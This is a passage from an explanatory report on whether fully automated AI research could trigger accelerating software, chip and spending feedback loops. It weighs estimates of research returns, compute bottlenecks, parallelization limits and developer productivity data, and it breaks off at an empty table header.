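Forethought doubts that estimates from factories apply to AI research. In the data behind such estimates, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies by a factor of about two, but full automation could raise the ratio of labour to computing by many powers of ten. Nobody has tested the formula over so wide a range. Estimates over longer periods tend to show weaker bottlenecks, possibly because companies gradually reorganise production around whichever input is plentiful. AI researchers might reorganise their work this way in weeks.

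Factory estimates also leave out the effect of better workers, because they measure only the effect of adding more. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median guess was six times. Although this comes from only eight people's guesses, it exceeds the fivefold ceiling that the manufacturing estimate implies for unlimited labour.

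Past growth in computing offers a rough test of the formula. Assume that over a decade a company's research staff grew 100-fold and its research computing a million-fold, and that both inputs started with equal weights. With ρ = −0.5, computing's weight would have fallen from 50% to 1% because computing became so plentiful relative to labour. With ρ = −0.2, it would have fallen to 14%. In either case, an efficient company would now spend at most a seventh of its research budget on computing, but developers seem to spend more than half. Total computing and labour therefore can't have been strong complements over the whole period, at least not in the way this formula describes.

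A bottleneck in near-frontier experiments passes the same test more easily. If the number of these experiments stayed constant while staff grew 100-fold, their weight would have risen from 50% to 72% with ρ = −0.2, which is close to what developers appear to spend. So the history of AI is evidence against a bottleneck in raw computing but not against one in large experiments.

Forethought argues that developers may not need large experiments. It also argues that the number of large experiments they could run has probably fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI computing, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. This is good evidence that experiments and research staff aren't perfect complements. If they were, research effort would have fallen along with the number of experiments. It is weaker evidence against moderate complements,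 because the growth in staff could have made up for the loss.

AI researchers could also get more out of experiments by choosing them more carefully, stopping unpromising ones early and making the code that runs them more efficient. Some ways of improving AI, such as giving an existing model better tools, need few large experiments. Because of such options, Forethought considers a ceiling below tenfold implausible and values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 most likely.

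This is a judgement about what abundant labour could do, and no measurement directly supports it. But a related thought experiment makes very low ceilings hard to defend. A company with OpenAI's chips whose staff thought at one-tenth of the normal speed would presumably progress much more slowly. It would be a strange coincidence if the gains from faster thinking ran out just above the speed of today's human researchers. A defender of the bottleneck could answer that such a company would have more computing power than it could use, whereas real researchers constantly ask for more.

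Forethought puts the chance of a software explosion, defined as a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware, at 10–40%. It expects limited computing power to matter little at first and perhaps a great deal later. In the formula, however, the value of ρ makes a difference fairly early. With 1,000 times today's labour, research runs at 32 times its present speed if ρ is 0 but at only ten times if ρ is −0.2.

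AI labour also needs chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI did not give the starting share, so the current share may still be small. But if a developer's stock of chips is fixed, every AI researcher it adds leaves less computing for experiments.

### People, data and training time

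Amdahl's law limits how much AI can speed up a project when only people can do some of the tasks. The law comes from parallel computing, where the part of a program that must run in sequence limits how much extra processors can help. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to work that people do with AI, and treats the novel part of a task as the part that AI can't speed up. If people still have to spend 10% of the original time on a project, the project can become at most ten times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. If they have to spend 1%, the limit is 100 times as fast.

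Amdahl's law assumes that the project stays the same. *The Novelty Bottleneck* contrasts it with Gustafson's law, which describes what happens when people use additional processors to solve larger problems instead of solving the same ones sooner. Researchers with abundant AI labour might similarly attempt projects that used to be too big.

AI can also take over more of the remaining work, and the ceiling doubles each time the human share halves. Tasks that only people can do would cause a lasting slowdown only if automation stalled. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research leads to an explosion despite such tasks. But they know of no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. They mention as a current weakness that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or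 days.

Data may be scarcer in some fields than in others. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly replaced internet text by letting models attempt problems and learn from automatic checks of their answers. This method suits AI research because an agent can change a training program and measure whether it runs faster. In biology, checking an answer may require waiting for a laboratory experiment.

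Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most of what is counted as algorithmic progress is improvement in data. Better filtering of internet text probably gives a one-time gain, but AI could help build new practice problems and tests indefinitely. Other researchers find that most past algorithmic improvements let models learn more from the same data. If so, a shortage of data would matter less.

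More efficient algorithms only partly remove the delay caused by long training runs. If efficiency doubles, a developer can train a better model in the same three months or an equally good one in six weeks, but it can't get both gains in full. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much long training runs would limit progress.

### How many researchers can work at once?

Even with enough chips and data, a million AI researchers may not achieve much more than 100,000 would. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) starts by contrasting research with ordinary production. Two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but two teams that discover the same algorithm have produced only one algorithm. More researchers help only if they can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results.

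Jones's equation allows for some duplication through λ, but it still implies that enough researchers could make technology advance at any speed. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. He therefore adds an input called parallelization technology, meaning whatever lets researchers divide, coordinate and combine their work. Effective research effort is limited by raw effort or by this technology, whichever is scarcer.

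Experiment time is one limit, because many calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a developer run more experiments at once but can't shorten each one indefinitely. Coordination is another limit. *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites Brooks's law, under which communication work grows with the square of a team's size. Ten researchers form 45 pairs, and 1,000 form about 500,000.

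AI systems doing research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. New copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experimental records without months of training. Trammell expects this to bring a one-time increase, perhaps by a large factor, in the number that can usefully work together. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that 100 Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

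The consequences depend on how fast the limit rises. Suppose the limit on how much research effort a developer can use at once grows in proportion to A^p, where A is algorithmic efficiency, and already applies when AI takes over the research. With r = 1.5 and efficiency initially tripling each year, the outcomes match three cases that Trammell distinguishes.

- If p is at least 1, the limit rises as fast as the AI workforce. The equation reaches infinity after about 2.7 years, just as it does without the limit.
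- If p is between 2/3 and 1, growth still explodes, but later. With p = 0.8 it takes about 6.8 years.
- If p is 2/3, efficiency keeps growing exponentially without accelerating.

Growth would slow down if p were below 2/3. This threshold is 1/r, so a high r isn't enough to predict an explosion. Trammell thinks that researchers were usually scarcer than ways to coordinate them during the periods used to estimate r. Data from such periods provide little information about p.

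Trammell's argument mainly concerns the number of researchers. Each AI researcher could also become more intelligent, which would speed up research without further division of labour. To measure the limit, he proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed time to work on the same problem, such as speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small open-source language model.

METR has tested how agents' progress on NanoGPT depends on spending. According to Cunningham and colleagues, human contributors' labour costs roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up. Agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. The agents' curve comes from a single run, and it doesn't show whether they were duplicating work or had used up the easy improvements. Still, spending more on AI labour evidently didn't produce proportionally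 more progress.

### Growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues use a simple model to explain why AI that helps with only part of training produces growth spurts. Overall efficiency A depends on two processes with efficiencies A₁ and A₂, both of which every training run needs. Their computing costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If AI improves only the second process, each further improvement matters less, because that process accounts for a shrinking share of the total cost. The table starts with equal costs and holds A₁ fixed.

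| Improvement in the process that AI helps with | Overall improvement | Overall gain from a further 1% |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.0-fold | 0.50% |
| 3-fold | 1.5-fold | 0.25% |
| 10-fold | 1.8-fold | 0.09% |
| 100-fold | 1.98-fold | 0.01% |

The last column is an elasticity, one of the links in the feedback path. When it falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the path becomes 50 times weaker, even if AI is as good at improving the process as before. An acceleration that looked self-sustaining then turns out to be temporary.

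Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest early gains where developers can check results with little computing, such as in making trained models run faster. Testing a new model architecture takes much more. If AI later learns to improve that slower process, progress can speed up again. A forecaster should therefore give more weight to overall efficiency than to impressive gains in one component, and should check whether AI has begun to help with the parts that now take most of the computing.

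### Acceleration in narrow skills

Algorithmic efficiency can accelerate even if AI improves only at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues call the skills that help find better algorithms "narrow capabilities" and the skills that determine AI's value in the rest of the economy "broad capabilities".

Even if algorithmic efficiency accelerates, broad capabilities may not, because better algorithms may gradually do less to improve them. With λ = 1 and β = 2/3 under full automation, the total elasticity of the feedback is 1.33, so efficiency accelerates. Suppose each 1% rise in efficiency weakens its effect on broad capabilities by 0.5%. Subtracting 0.5 from 1.33 leaves 0.83, which is below the threshold of 1 that broad capabilities need to accelerate. Their growth would then slow down even as algorithmic efficiency accelerated towards infinity.

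AI progress could speed up in only some areas if broad skills depend on data that better algorithms can't supply, such as the results of medical trials. The acceleration would probably still extend beyond AI research, and Cunningham and colleagues think it could include mathematics, programming and other work where a computer can check the answer. It could spread further if, for instance, AI discovered algorithms that learn from very few examples and keep learning while people use them.

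The trends that forecasters extend could therefore diverge. Algorithmic efficiency might accelerate first, followed by the time horizon, which METR measures largely on software tasks. Neither acceleration would show that AI was also improving faster at work whose results take months to judge.

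## How strong is the feedback in AI research?

With AI doing all the research on a fixed stock of chips, progress would accelerate only if the returns to research (r) were above 1. Since 2024 several groups have estimated r for AI from data on human research, and their central estimates range from well below 1 to about 4. Others have estimated how strong the feedback is today, while people still do much of the research.

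### Dividing one growth rate by another

In Jones's equation, technology that grows at a steady rate g while research effort grows at the rate n satisfies g = r · n. Turning this around gives a way to measure the returns:

r = g / n

If algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months and research effort doubles every twelve, r is 12/8, or 1.5.

The ratio equals r only if g is constant. Cunningham and colleagues show why by working out how fast g itself changes:

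growth rate of g = λn − βg

When g is steady, the left side is zero and g/n equals λ/β, which is r. When g is rising, the left side is positive and g/n is smaller than r. Suppose λ and β are both 1, and efficiency and effort both triple each year. If developers then start to raise effort ninefold a year, efficiency still only triples at first, so g/n drops from 1 to 0.5 although r is still 1. Cunningham and colleagues consider steady growth a reasonable assumption for the past but don't expect it to hold if feedback comes to dominate.

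Effort must also include everything that contributed to progress. Leaving out an input that grew faster than the others makes r come out too high, and leaving out one that grew more slowly makes it too low. Leaving out one that grew at the same rate doesn't change r, because only growth rates enter the formula. Finally, λ and β must stay the same once AI does the work. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have tested such equations on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates an intelligence explosion would involve.

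### The first estimates

Later work starts from a 2024 study by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, which measured effort by the number of researchers in a field. Forethought reports their central estimates for five fields.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best use of limited resources) | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (how little data a system needs to learn by trial and error) | 1.6 |
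| Boolean satisfiability (finding true-or-false values that meet a set of conditions) | 3.5 |

Forethought considers computer vision the most relevant of these to leading AI systems. Its training efficiency doubled about every nine months from 2012 to 2022, so an r of 1.4 implies that the number of researchers doubled roughly every 13 months. The 5th to 95th percentile range for r was 0.8 to 2.4, which doesn't account for the possibility that the number of researchers is the wrong measure of effort.

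Forethought also made a rough estimate of r for algorithms in general. Across many types of algorithm, the median gain in efficiency on large problems was 28% a year. Programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7% a year between 1970 and 2014. Together, these rates give an r of about 4. But most programmers don't invent algorithms, so their number is a poor measure of research effort, and Forethought puts little weight on the result.

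Forethought then adjusted the estimates of r to include progress that training efficiency leaves out. Fine-tuning, better tools and faster ways to run models might raise r by a factor of up to two. New capabilities, as opposed to more efficient versions of old ones, might double it again. After these adjustments, Forethought's best guess for r was 1 to 4.

Forethought lowered that guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which the stock of chips stays fixed. In the past, researchers had more computing for experiments each year, and each increase also made new kinds of algorithm practical, so they could look for the easiest improvements at a scale nobody had worked at before. With fixed hardware, they would lose that source of easy discoveries. The final range includes values above and below the threshold, and it depends more on these judgement-based adjustments than on the original data.

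### Counting computing as an input

In 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, measuring research effort by the amount of publishing in each field. Their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models. Chan and colleagues give the 90% interval for language models as 1.07 to 3.21, which is entirely above the threshold. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71.

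Publication counts are a poor measure of research effort because ideas cross between fields. Most language models use residual connections, which carry information past a layer of the network unchanged, an idea that came largely from computer vision research. Publication counts also leave out the computing power that researchers used.

Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, based on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. The company's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computing about 3.7-fold, while algorithmic efficiency tripled each year. As continuous annual rates, these are 0.85, 1.3 and 1.1. Computing took about two-thirds of research spending, so combined effort grew at (2/3 × 1.3) + (1/3 × 0.85), or about 1.15. The table, based on these figures, shows how much the treatment of computing matters.

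| Treatment of computing | Calculation | Value to compare with 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored, with staff as the only input | 1.1 / 0.85 | 1.3 |
| Counted as part of research effort | 1.1 / 1.15 | 0.96 |
| Counted, and held fixed after AI takes over | 0.96 × 1/3 | 0.3 |

The value in the top row is close to the estimates based on counts of researchers or publications. Some of the progress attributed to researchers in those estimates may therefore have come from their growing supply of chips.

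The bottom row applies if AI labour multiplies while computing stays the same. Labour has a weight of one-third, so doubling AI labour raises research effort by only a third of a doubling. Multiplying the three field estimates by one-third reduces them from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. Even the top of the interval for language models falls from 3.21 to 1.07. On these figures, full automation of research would probably not cause a software-only acceleration.

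That conclusion depends on an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between labour and computing. The cut is too large if AI labour can replace experiments more easily than this, and too small if it replaces them less easily.

The estimate of r from OpenAI's figures may also be too low. OpenAI has drawn on academic research, where staff and computing probably grew more slowly than at the company. Including that research would lower the growth rate of effort and so raise the estimate. Ho and Whitfill concluded that experiments would help more than further statistics of this kind. For example, an experiment could give research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and compare what they discover.

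### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score from Epoch AI that places models on one scale from their results on many benchmarks. The strength of the feedback is then the product of three numbers:

strength = r × (research effort gained per ECI point) × (ECI points gained from better algorithms)

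They set r to 1 because both algorithmic efficiency and research effort have roughly tripled each year. For the last number they use 6.5, the rise in ECI each time training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.72). They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, so doubling efficiency adds 6.5 × ln 2, or about 4.5 ECI points.

The feedback sustains itself if the product is above 1, which requires research effort to rise by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, per ECI point. This is a continuous rate, equivalent to an ordinary increase of about 17%. With r = 1, each doubling of efficiency has to double research effort, which takes 4.5 successive increases of 17%.

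Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. By this calculation, Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

Nobody has measured that, so Cunningham and colleagues look at a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its coding agent, Claude Code. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at that time. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. The gain per point is therefore

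ln 4 / 16 = 0.087

or about 9% as an ordinary percentage. Compared with the threshold of 0.154, the feedback has about 56% of the strength it needs. A doubling of algorithmic efficiency would raise research effort by about 48% instead of 100%.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold uplift (the factor by which AI raises the output of its users) is very likely too high, because it comes from the engineers' own impressions. The comparison also mixes two models, since the engineers were describing Claude Mythos Preview but the 16-point gain is that of Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview scored higher than Opus 4.8, the uplift per point was smaller.

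Another way to estimate the gain is from spending. AI's contribution to research effort depends on how much one ECI point improves each AI researcher and on the share of the research budget spent on running them. Cunningham and colleagues derive that one point is worth 15–30% more AI researchers. At 30%, a developer would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold, and at 15%, even the whole budget wouldn't quite be enough. The data behind the 15–30% range date from 2023 and come from two studies of different tasks, so today's values could be quite different.

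### Why the figure may be rising

The 9% is an average over 16 points, and a recent point probably adds more than an early one. For example, Cunningham and colleagues say that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Suppose that the first eight points raised productivity to 1.4 times its original level and the last eight raised it to 4 times. The average would still be 9%, but the later points would have added about 14% each, not far below the threshold of 17%.

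Some evidence supports a rise. Anthropic engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also compared Claude's AI research decisions with those of its human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 made the better decision half of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

Lines of code are a weak measure of research because agents can easily write more code than a task needs. The comparison of decisions is more relevant because people still mostly control which research steps to take next. But neither result can be converted into a percentage per ECI point. Chan and colleagues conclude that the productivity gains from AI have not reached the threshold but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

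### Is the feedback five to ten times too weak?

The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), he argues that the feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He uses a model from the Elasticity Institute, the research group of Cunningham and colleagues. Their own rough estimate implies that the feedback needs to be only about 1.8 times stronger.

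The choice of inputs can explain a difference of this size. When engineers work four times as fast, research speeds up by less, because much of it consists of experiments that need computing power. If engineers' work has a weight of one-third, a fourfold uplift raises total research effort only by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. A METR survey of technical workers in early 2026 also found smaller uplifts than Anthropic's, between 1.4 and 2. The table shows how many times stronger the feedback would have to be under each assumption, with r = 1 and a gain of 16 ECI points.

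| Uplift since early 2025 | If it applies to all research effort | If it applies to one-third of research effort |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 1.8 times | 5.3 times |
| 2-fold | 3.6 times | 11 times |
| 1.4-fold | 7.3 times | 22 times |

Naam's range is therefore plausible for the recent past. Uplifts of two to four times on a third of the work give almost exactly the same range. Cunningham and colleagues apply the uplift to all of research in their estimate, which they acknowledge overstates the feedback.

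Naam also makes more general arguments, which the economics writer Noah Smith summarises in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026). According to data from OpenAI, AI can automate only short parts of the research process. Because of diminishing returns, each further gain in capability should speed up research by less, and faster progress would need exponentially more computing and money. Smith also cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has become more expensive and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

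However, progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, as in the earlier example with r = 1.5. The growing difficulty rules out an explosion only if the research effort needed for each advance grows faster than the AI workforce.

Naam's figure is also a poor guide to what would happen after full automation, because it describes feedback while people still do much of the research. In the earlier model where AI has a weight of s in research, the strength of the feedback is r · s. If r is 1, feedback that is five to ten times too weak means s is between 0.1 and 0.2. Full automation would raise s to 1 and bring the feedback up to the threshold, even if ideas stayed just as hard to find. If r is above 1, the feedback would pass the threshold before full automation.

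AI's weight could also rise quickly. According to Smith, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from making mistakes with four-digit sums in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Patel says that in both fields AI can check its answers and practise thousands of times. This is a good reason to expect AI to get better quickly at speeding up code, but a weaker reason to expect this for research that needs large training runs.

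This reply to Naam assumes that s can reach 1. If experiments have a weight of two-thirds and AI labour can replace them only moderately well, s can't rise above one-third on a fixed stock of chips. Even with full automation, the feedback would then be too weak unless r were above 3. So Naam could be right about the outcome, but mainly because computing is scarce rather than because today's feedback is weak.

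### How measurement errors change the answer

All these calculations depend on two growth rates that nobody knows precisely. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. The table shows the value of r that each estimate implies if research effort doubles or triples each year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | r if effort doubles | r if effort triples |
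|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small training runs) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (the largest training runs) | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold (central estimate) | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (including progress after the main training run) | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10-fold (a high estimate that also includes later stages) | 3.3 | 2.1 |

These differences are large enough to reverse the conclusion about today's models. With r = 2.1, one ECI point would have to raise research effort by only about 8%, less than the rough estimate of 9%. The feedback would already sustain itself if the fourfold uplift were real and applied to all research. If the uplift applied to only a third of research, the feedback would still be about 2.5 times too weak.

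Much of the uncertainty about research effort comes from staff numbers, because the published figures include people who do no research. If a company's sales staff grew faster than its research staff, its research effort grew more slowly than its headcount, and r is higher than an estimate based on headcount. Headcount also doesn't show whether new employees are as good as earlier ones.

Training data is a different problem, because developers buy it from specialised companies and there are hardly any public estimates of how much they spend. Suppose these purchases supply half of each year's improvement, measured in doublings, but aren't counted as research effort. The researchers themselves then raise efficiency only 1.7-fold a year instead of threefold, and r falls from 1 to 0.5. This weakens the feedback if only human experts can make the data, because faster AI researchers won't speed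 up that part of the improvement. If AI can make the data, that part is still in the feedback.

The most serious problem may be that algorithmic gains depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues documented this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the source of the two lowest growth rates in the table. Researchers usually calculate algorithmic efficiency as the improvement left after subtracting the effect of more computing. This method counts the whole gain as algorithmic even if the algorithm works well only because training runs have grown.

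Chan and colleagues expect this to make estimates of r too high for a period when computing grows slowly or not at all. It also weakens the ECI calculation. The figure of 6.5 comes from models trained with different amounts of computing, and it applies to better algorithms only if they improve a model the way more computing does. A new algorithm that helps little at the current scale would add fewer points than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold above 15%.

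Progress in areas other than training could instead raise r. The estimates mostly leave out ways to run models with less compute, which would let a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips. Nobody has separately measured the returns to research on that kind of efficiency.

Companies could settle some of this with data they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. They also propose a randomised trial to measure how much productivity rises with AI capability. With r = 1, research at the threshold would be about 2.2 times as productive with a model that scored five ECI points higher. If Naam is right, the gain would be only 8–17%.

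## What do better chips and more money add?

Estimates for a fixed stock of chips assume that AI can speed up its own progress only through better software. In practice, chips keep improving, and AI companies spend much of their growing revenue on more of them. Both could also create feedback loops. Two loops that are each too weak to sustain an acceleration alone can sustain one together if each speeds up the other.

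### Research in several sectors

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends Jones's equation from one field of research to a network of fields. Each field has its own level of technology and its own diminishing returns, and progress in one can make research in the others more productive. For instance, OpenAI trains its models on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia uses AI to help design them. Higher economic output also pays for more research in every field. Growth becomes superexponential if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

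Percentage improvements get harder to find much faster in some sectors than in others. In *Basil Halperin*, Benzell and Fradkin interview one of the paper's four economists, who puts this rate, β, at about 0.2 for chips, 1 for software and 3 for the economy as a whole. With λ = 1, the returns to research (r) are then 5, 1 and one-third. AI labour that moves into chip research therefore adds far more to the feedback than the same amount of AI labour in an average industry.

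### Two loops that need each other

A simple example shows how the loops combine. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and B the performance of chips per dollar. On a fixed chip budget, the amount of AI labour is proportional to A · B, because better algorithms and better chips both let a developer run more AI researchers. Suppose that AI has a weight of 0.8 in software research and only 0.1 in chip research, and that human effort is constant. With Halperin's values of β, and leaving out constants,

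dA/dt = (A·B)^0.8 · A^(1−1) = A^0.8 · B^0.8

dB/dt = (A·B)^0.1 · B^(1−0.2) = A^0.1 · B^0.9

The four exponents are elasticities, and together they form the feedback matrix.

| | Effect of 1% better software | Effect of 1% better chips |
|---|---|---|
| On the flow of software improvements | +0.8% | +0.8% |
| On the flow of chip improvements | +0.1% | +0.9% |

If chips stopped improving, only the 0.8 in the top left would matter. It is below 1, the threshold for a single loop, so software progress would slow down. If software stopped improving, chip progress would slow down too, because 0.9 is also below 1.

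When both improve, the quantity to compare with 1 is the matrix's dominant eigenvalue. An eigenvalue is a factor by which the matrix can scale a combination of changes without altering their proportions, and the dominant one is the largest. For this matrix, the eigenvalues e solve

(0.8 − e) · (0.9 − e) = 0.8 × 0.1

which gives e ≈ 1.14 and e ≈ 0.56. The dominant eigenvalue is 1.14, so the two loops together sustain an acceleration. To check this, let software get 1% better and chips 0.42% better. The flow of software improvements rises by 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.42, or 1.14%, and the flow of chip improvements by 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.42, or 0.48%. Both flows have risen by more than the technologies themselves, so both growth rates go up.

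A shortcut for examples of this form is to multiply each sector's r by AI's weight in its research and add the results. The dominant eigenvalue is above 1 exactly when this sum is. Here the sum is 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.3, so the eigenvalue is also above 1.

The acceleration is slow at first. If algorithmic efficiency initially triples each year and chip performance per dollar initially grows 49% a year, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency takes about six years to double, and the equations give infinite values after about 13 years.

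### Money as a feedback loop

80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* illustrates the money loop with a single chip. If the chip costs about $2 an hour to run and can do the work of a skilled office worker, it could earn $20 an hour or more, which gives its owner a strong reason to buy another. The new chip can run more AI workers and help train better ones, so revenue could more than double when computing doubles.

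Cunningham and colleagues note that the output in such a model can be a country's GDP or the revenue of one AI company. A single company can buy many more chips without moving their price much, so this loop can work long before AI has any visible effect on the economy. They add up three channels, and acceleration is self-sustaining if the total exceeds 1:

- better AI speeds up research on algorithms
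- better AI earns money that buys training compute and data
- better AI earns money that buys computing for experiments and for AI researchers

Their rough estimate for the first channel was 0.56. If 1% more effective compute raises a company's revenue by 0.3%, and its purchases of computing rise in proportion, the second channel adds 0.3, ignoring data. If r is 1 and computing has a weight of two-thirds in research, the third adds 0.3 × 2/3, or 0.2. The total is then 1.06, which is just enough. With Naam's lower view of the first channel, say 0.15, the total would be only 0.65.

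The revenue elasticity of 0.3 is an assumption, and past growth suggests a higher one. According to 80,000 Hours, leading AI companies have increased their computing power three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold. If algorithms also improved threefold a year, effective compute would have grown about tenfold a year, which implies an elasticity of roughly 0.6. That would put the total above 1 even on Naam's view.

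But this figure assumes that better AI caused all of the growth in revenue. Some of that growth surely came from new customers discovering existing products, and it can't continue indefinitely. The supply of chips also hasn't grown as one would expect if the loop were this strong. By Epoch AI's count, the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth may have slowed further since then, but the signs are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

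Individual companies can still speed up sharply. Epoch AI reports that between the second and third quarters of 2026, the number of Google TPUs that Broadcom shipped rose by about 65%, and their total computing power doubled. That implies the average chip was about 1.2 times as powerful, so most of that quarter's growth came from buying more chips.

### The six-year simulation

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation, with parameters chosen to match recent trends in AI progress. Full automation of software research, together with 5% automation in the other sectors, produced a finite-time singularity within six years.

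The shortcut suggests why so little automation elsewhere matters. With Halperin's values, full automation of software research contributes 1 × 1 = 1, which is exactly the threshold. Automating 5% of chip research adds 0.05 × 5, or 0.25, while automating 5% of the rest of research adds less than 0.02. Automating 5% of goods production adds about 0.05, because machines can then make more machines. The total is roughly 1.3. This sum is much cruder than the paper's model, but it shows how heavily the result depends on chips.

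One of its weakest inputs also concerns chips. In the interview, Benzell and Fradkin objected that the value of 0.2 counts only the semiconductor industry's own researchers, although people who wrote design software or built mobile phones also contributed to Moore's law. Halperin agreed, and said that a new estimate would find stronger diminishing returns and make a singularity less likely. If the true value were 0.4, the dominant eigenvalue in the two-sector example would fall from 1.14 to 1.04. AI would restore some of the lost feedback if it also automated the work of those outside contributors.

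The simulation also depends on its parameters holding far beyond the range of the data. Halperin told Benzell and Fradkin that he saw no reason to expect this over roughly ten orders of magnitude of growth. He said he regards such models as mathematical fables that are useful for checking an argument, and does not treat them as forecasts. His own odds were much lower than the six-year figure might suggest. He gave a 10 or 15% chance of "things getting really crazy" before 2030, and a 50 to 80% chance of it happening between 2035 and 2050.

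Bottlenecks were his main reason for caution. He put the chance that they would not matter at only 5 or 10%, and said the model he was describing left them out. The working paper includes an analysis of bottlenecks, in which they do not overturn the result if task automation advances fast enough.

Under Amdahl's law, the limit on the speed of research doubles each time the human share of the work halves. Once that limit applies, if AI takes over half of the remaining human work each year, research effort can only double each year, whereas in recent years it has tripled. To keep research effort tripling, AI would have to take over two-thirds of the remaining work every year, and for growth to keep accelerating, that fraction would have to keep rising. This could happen, since more capable AI should also be better at taking over tasks, but the speed of automation then matters as much as diminishing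 returns do.

### Forethought's odds for three loops

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) separates chip technology (research and design) from chip production, which includes building factories. It gives a rough probability that each feedback loop could sustain an acceleration by itself once AI does all the work.

| Loop | Estimate of r | Chance that the loop alone sustains acceleration |
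|---|---|---|
| Software | about 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6) | about 50% |
| Chip technology | about 4, less an allowance for physical limits | about 65% |
| Chip production | above 1 | about 80% |

The estimate of r for chip technology starts at 5, the value from the history of Moore's law. Forethought assumes that human thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to this research, which lowers r to 3. It then doubles r to 6 because better chips also allow more capable models, and lowers it to 4 because the easiest improvements are gone. Forethought makes a final reduction, which it does not quantify, because experts warn that present chip technology is nearing fundamental limits. The doubling is the least certain step, but r would stay above 1 without it unless the other reductions were large.

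The argument for chip production starts from the economic idea that twice as many workers with twice as many factories and tools can make about twice as much. Today's economy can reinvest its output in factories but can't use it to produce more workers. Robots that could build chip factories and more robots would remove that restriction. Production would then be right at the threshold, and any improvement in robot technology would move it past. This is why Forethought gives this loop the highest probability, 80%, even though it is the furthest from existing today. That estimate applies only once such robots exist.

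When the loops are combined, their r values add up, much as in the shortcut above. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together and about 90% for all three loops. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one was strong enough alone would already be 83% for the first two and 97% for all three. Forethought's numbers are lower because it thinks the loops could fail for a shared reason. For example, if greater intelligence helped research very little, every loop would be weaker. These probabilities exclude the effects of regulation and any decision to slow down.

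### How long can spending outgrow the economy?

A feedback loop that depends on spending can't grow much faster than the economy indefinitely. Wachter and Wachter (2026) put the capital spending of the five companies that build most AI infrastructure at $155 billion in 2022 and a forecast $755 billion in 2026, or growth of about 49% a year. Not all of this spending is on AI. The table projects it forward at the same rate and compares it with US output, assuming output is about $32 trillion in 2026 and grows by 5% a year including inflation.

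| Year | Spending by the five companies | Share of US output |
|---|---|---|
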